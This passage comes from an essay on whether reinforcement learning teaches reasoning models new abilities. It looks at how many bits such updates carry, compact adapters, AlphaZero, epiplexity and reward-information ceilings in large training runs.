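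The remaining difference is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 22 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, this gain would count as elicitation under pass@k, because the base model would also solve the problem. If the problem took twenty such steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts, too rarely to detect with any practical number of attempts. The trained model would succeed 36 per cent of the time, so the same improvement in each step would count as a new ability.

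## Whether few bits means little was taught

If a few hundred bits can make a base model much better at mathematics, reinforcement learning may seem to have taught it almost nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. The update carries few bits.
2. An ability that a model learns in training takes many bits.
3. So the ability was already in the base model.
4. So reasoning training teaches little.

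The first premise holds for compact adapters, such as the 7,726-bit one that Zhu and colleagues made. The weight changes from full training take far more bits to list, but that doesn't show that training taught a lot. If a short update is enough for most of the gain, that part of the gain doesn't depend on the extra bits in a longer one.

### What a short update cannot contain

Learning a fact with 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, so learning 1,000 unrelated facts of this kind takes about 10,000 bits. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained hold at most 208 bits, enough for about 20 such facts. Training those numbers therefore can't have taught the model many new facts, and nearly everything it knows about mathematics must come from the base model.

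*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) supports the argument with an even simpler kind of update. Its "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to the model's activations at every position, whatever the input. Any difference between the model's answers to two questions must therefore come from the frozen base model. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, the shift adapter raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter reached 74.5. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA adapter 9.2 million. The tasks were mostly classification and question answering, and the adapters learned from labelled answers instead of rewards.

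They also tried both adapters on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but the shift adapter worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. It worked for most scripts only once the model had learned enough in pretraining, as we would expect if the argument is right.

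But a constant shift can also store something new. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on a letter cipher and a table of word pairs, both with arbitrary rules that the model could not have learned in pretraining, and the adapters did as well as LoRA. To separate new material from existing ability, they check whether the gain extends to inputs outside the training data. A newly learned cipher could also pass that test, because a model that has learned a substitute for each letter can apply it to new words. A key that rearranges the 26 letters takes only about 88 bits.

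Useful procedures can be just as short. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits in 17 characters of Python, `while b:a,b=b,a%b`, or 136 bits. Someone who can divide but doesn't know the method gains a new ability from those 136 bits. The second premise is therefore plausible for large collections of facts but false for short general rules.

### From a page of rules to superhuman play

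AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a more dramatic counterexample. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go.

The rules of Go fit on a page of 3,000 characters, which takes at most 24,000 bits, but the trained network's weights take up megabytes. As with RLVR, an exact rerun of the training would rebuild those weights, so the trained network has a short description, even though the network could not play well before training.

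The rules determine the best move in every position, but finding it by checking every possible continuation would take far longer than any computer could run. Self-play put what the rules imply into a form the network could use in a fraction of a second. The skill is also specific to the game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the same network design learned all three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

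### Information for a learner with limited time

Neither Shannon information nor description length accounts for the work that AlphaZero's training did. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome, and a program without random inputs adds none. Description length has a similar limit. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, then for any computable function $f$,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

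where $c$ is a constant. Let $x$ be the rules and the random seed, and let $f$ be the training program. The trained weights $f(x)$ then need only a little more description than the rules, the seed and the program. The formula ignores running time, so a program that takes a century counts the same as one that takes a second.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes a time limit. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within $T$ steps of computation, and choose the one with the smallest total

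$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner.

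A rule that takes only 8 bits to specify can give a learner almost nothing to learn or a great deal. One experiment showed this with rows of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its old colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps from a random starting row. With rule 15 they soon learned everything there was to learn, and with rule 30 they made no progress because the result looked random. With rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computation, and they stored much more structure than with the other two.

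Information in the usual sense also doesn't depend on the order of the data, even though the order can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. The models that saw the board first had the harder prediction task, acquired more structure, and were later better at judging which side was ahead.

One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the training loss is above its final value at each token. If the loss falls steadily from 2 bits per token to 1 over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. This is a heuristic, and a more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller. Giving the model more computation can also lower the result. In a test with rule 54, models with enough computation to work through the rule step by step appeared to find the short rule itself, and the measured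 epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Epiplexity does not directly give a figure for RLVR, because it is about predicting a given body of data, while a model in RLVR writes its own text and learns from rewards. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could measure what data adds to an existing model, but they do not pursue this.

### A short update to an existing network

A good reply to the AlphaZero example is to restate the second premise to say that a new ability takes many bits if the decoder has to work quickly. AlphaZero is not a counterexample to that version, because its training built a whole network from scratch and the only known short way to describe that network is to repeat the training, which is a long calculation. Zhu and colleagues' adapter can be decoded quickly, since a computer with the base model can expand the 7,726 bits with a little matrix arithmetic.

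*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* draws the same contrast using the speed of learning. A program trained from scratch with reinforcement learning has to learn everything, including perception, so it may need millions of hours of play to master a simple Atari game that a person learns in minutes. Language models already have most of what they need, and can improve markedly in ten training steps.

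AlphaZero's training also provides a richer signal than a win or a loss, because the network learns to match move probabilities from a look-ahead search. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's website estimates this signal at hundreds of bits per game for the related program AlphaGo. Those bits come from computation, because the search uses only the rules and the current network. GRPO has no such search, so it has fewer ways to turn computation into useful targets.

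The reply makes a strong case that most of what a trained reasoning model uses was built in pretraining, but it does not show that the update was trivial to find. A small amount of information can be hard to find even when public information already determines it. In cryptography, for example, a public number of 2,048 bits may be the product of two secret primes. The product determines both primes, but in practice nobody can find them if they are well chosen. Someone who is given one of them, about 1,024 bits long, can quickly use it to read messages encrypted with the public number.

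Good updates to a language model seem much easier to find than that. There are about $4\times10^{62}$ possible settings of 208 bits, and Morris and colleagues found a useful one with 90,000 rollouts. Either useful settings are common, as the experiments with random weight changes suggest, or the gradient is effective at finding them. The short version of the second premise still fails for the cipher and for Euclid's method, which a decoder can apply immediately.

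### Three senses of "already there"

The conclusion that an ability was already in the base model can mean at least three things.

| Meaning | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The base model sometimes does it | Sample many answers | A correct solution in 1 of 100 attempts |
| A short update makes the model do it | Count the bits in the smallest update that works | An adapter of 13 numbers |
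| What the model has learned implies it | Derive it from what the model knows | The best move in Go, given the rules |

The number of bits in an update may not reflect how much it taught the model. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, picking out a successful attempt takes about 6.6 bits. Doing this for 10,000 such problems takes about 66,000 bits but doesn't help with the next problem. A general update that makes the model reliable on all of them could be much shorter or longer than that. Pass@k tests therefore don't determine the length of the update, and a short update doesn't show that the base model ever produced the behaviour unaided.

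In the weakest sense, an ability is "already there" if earlier learning implies it. The axioms of geometry imply every theorem in a geometry course, but students still learn something from the course. So the fact that an ability was already there in this sense is no reason to think that training taught little.

The answer also depends on how developers divide training into stages. The essay on information-theoretic inefficiency describes mid-training as a way to reduce the number of bits that reinforcement learning has to add. If developers move worked solutions into mid-training, the later update can need fewer bits even though the finished model is equally good.

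### A one-bit switch

A hypothetical base model has two complete behaviours stored in its weights. If it answers a problem at once, it is right 20 per cent of the time, and if it works step by step, it is right 80 per cent of the time. A single stored bit determines which behaviour it uses, and in the base model that bit always selects the quick answer.

Flipping the bit quadruples the model's accuracy. Pretraining may have needed millions of bits to build the step-by-step behaviour, and the update adds one. That one bit still makes a large difference, because someone who could not rely on the model before may be able to rely on it afterwards.

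In this example, a one-bit change would give the model the ability, but the base model never shows it in any number of samples. Ordinary policy-gradient training might never produce it either, because no rollout would contain it. The 42 writing systems are a less extreme real case, in which one fixed vector per layer is enough to change the script of everything the model writes.

The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on what "little" measures. A small number of bits can rule out learning many new facts, but it does not usefully limit how much accuracy can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning suggests that scarce reward information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. Its example is a DeepMind program that played Go at a superhuman level but could not play noughts and crosses against a child.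 The essay offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it on language models.

### Longer runs and larger models

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from short runs on mathematics with open models of a few billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that studies of reinforcement learning that starts without human-written reasoning have largely been limited to small models because of the cost of computation. The leading closed laboratories do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders can't measure how those weights changed.

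Some developers do publish details of much larger runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a model family, gives a batch of 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts per training step. The rollouts average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $2.6 million. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning kept improving a trillion-parameter model over "many thousands of steps".

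The table shows how many bits the rewards could supply if each rollout were graded right or wrong. The last two rows are illustrative and combine MiMo's batch size with assumed run lengths.

| Run | Rollouts | Reward-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, MATH | 320,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 670 kilobytes |
| MiMo's batch size for 1,000 steps | 25 million | 3.1 megabytes |
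| MiMo's batch size for 5,000 steps | 125 million | 16 megabytes |

After 213 steps at MiMo's batch size, a run passes the ceiling for all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. MiMo's true ceiling could be several times higher than in the table, because its graders give more detailed scores than right or wrong. A score with 16 equally likely levels would carry four bits. As in smaller runs, predictable or repeated verdicts would lower the total, and tool output could add information that the rewards don't supply.

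Even 125 million bits is tiny compared with the information available in pretraining. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens, and the Oxford Martin essay estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. That would give 90 trillion bits, about 700,000 times as many. But 125 million bits could in principle specify 12.5 million of the ten-bit facts in the earlier example, whereas 208 bits could specify about 20. The counting argument against new facts is therefore strong for a tiny adapter but much weaker for a run of this length, unless someone shows that a tiny adapter would do as well in such a run.

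Microsoft AI's model is also a reason for caution about the third step. It had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began, and its developers tried to keep AI-generated text out of the pretraining data. The finished model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. But its mid-training emphasised mathematics, science and programming, so the base model may already have solved many such problems occasionally. The score alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added to what the model had already learned.
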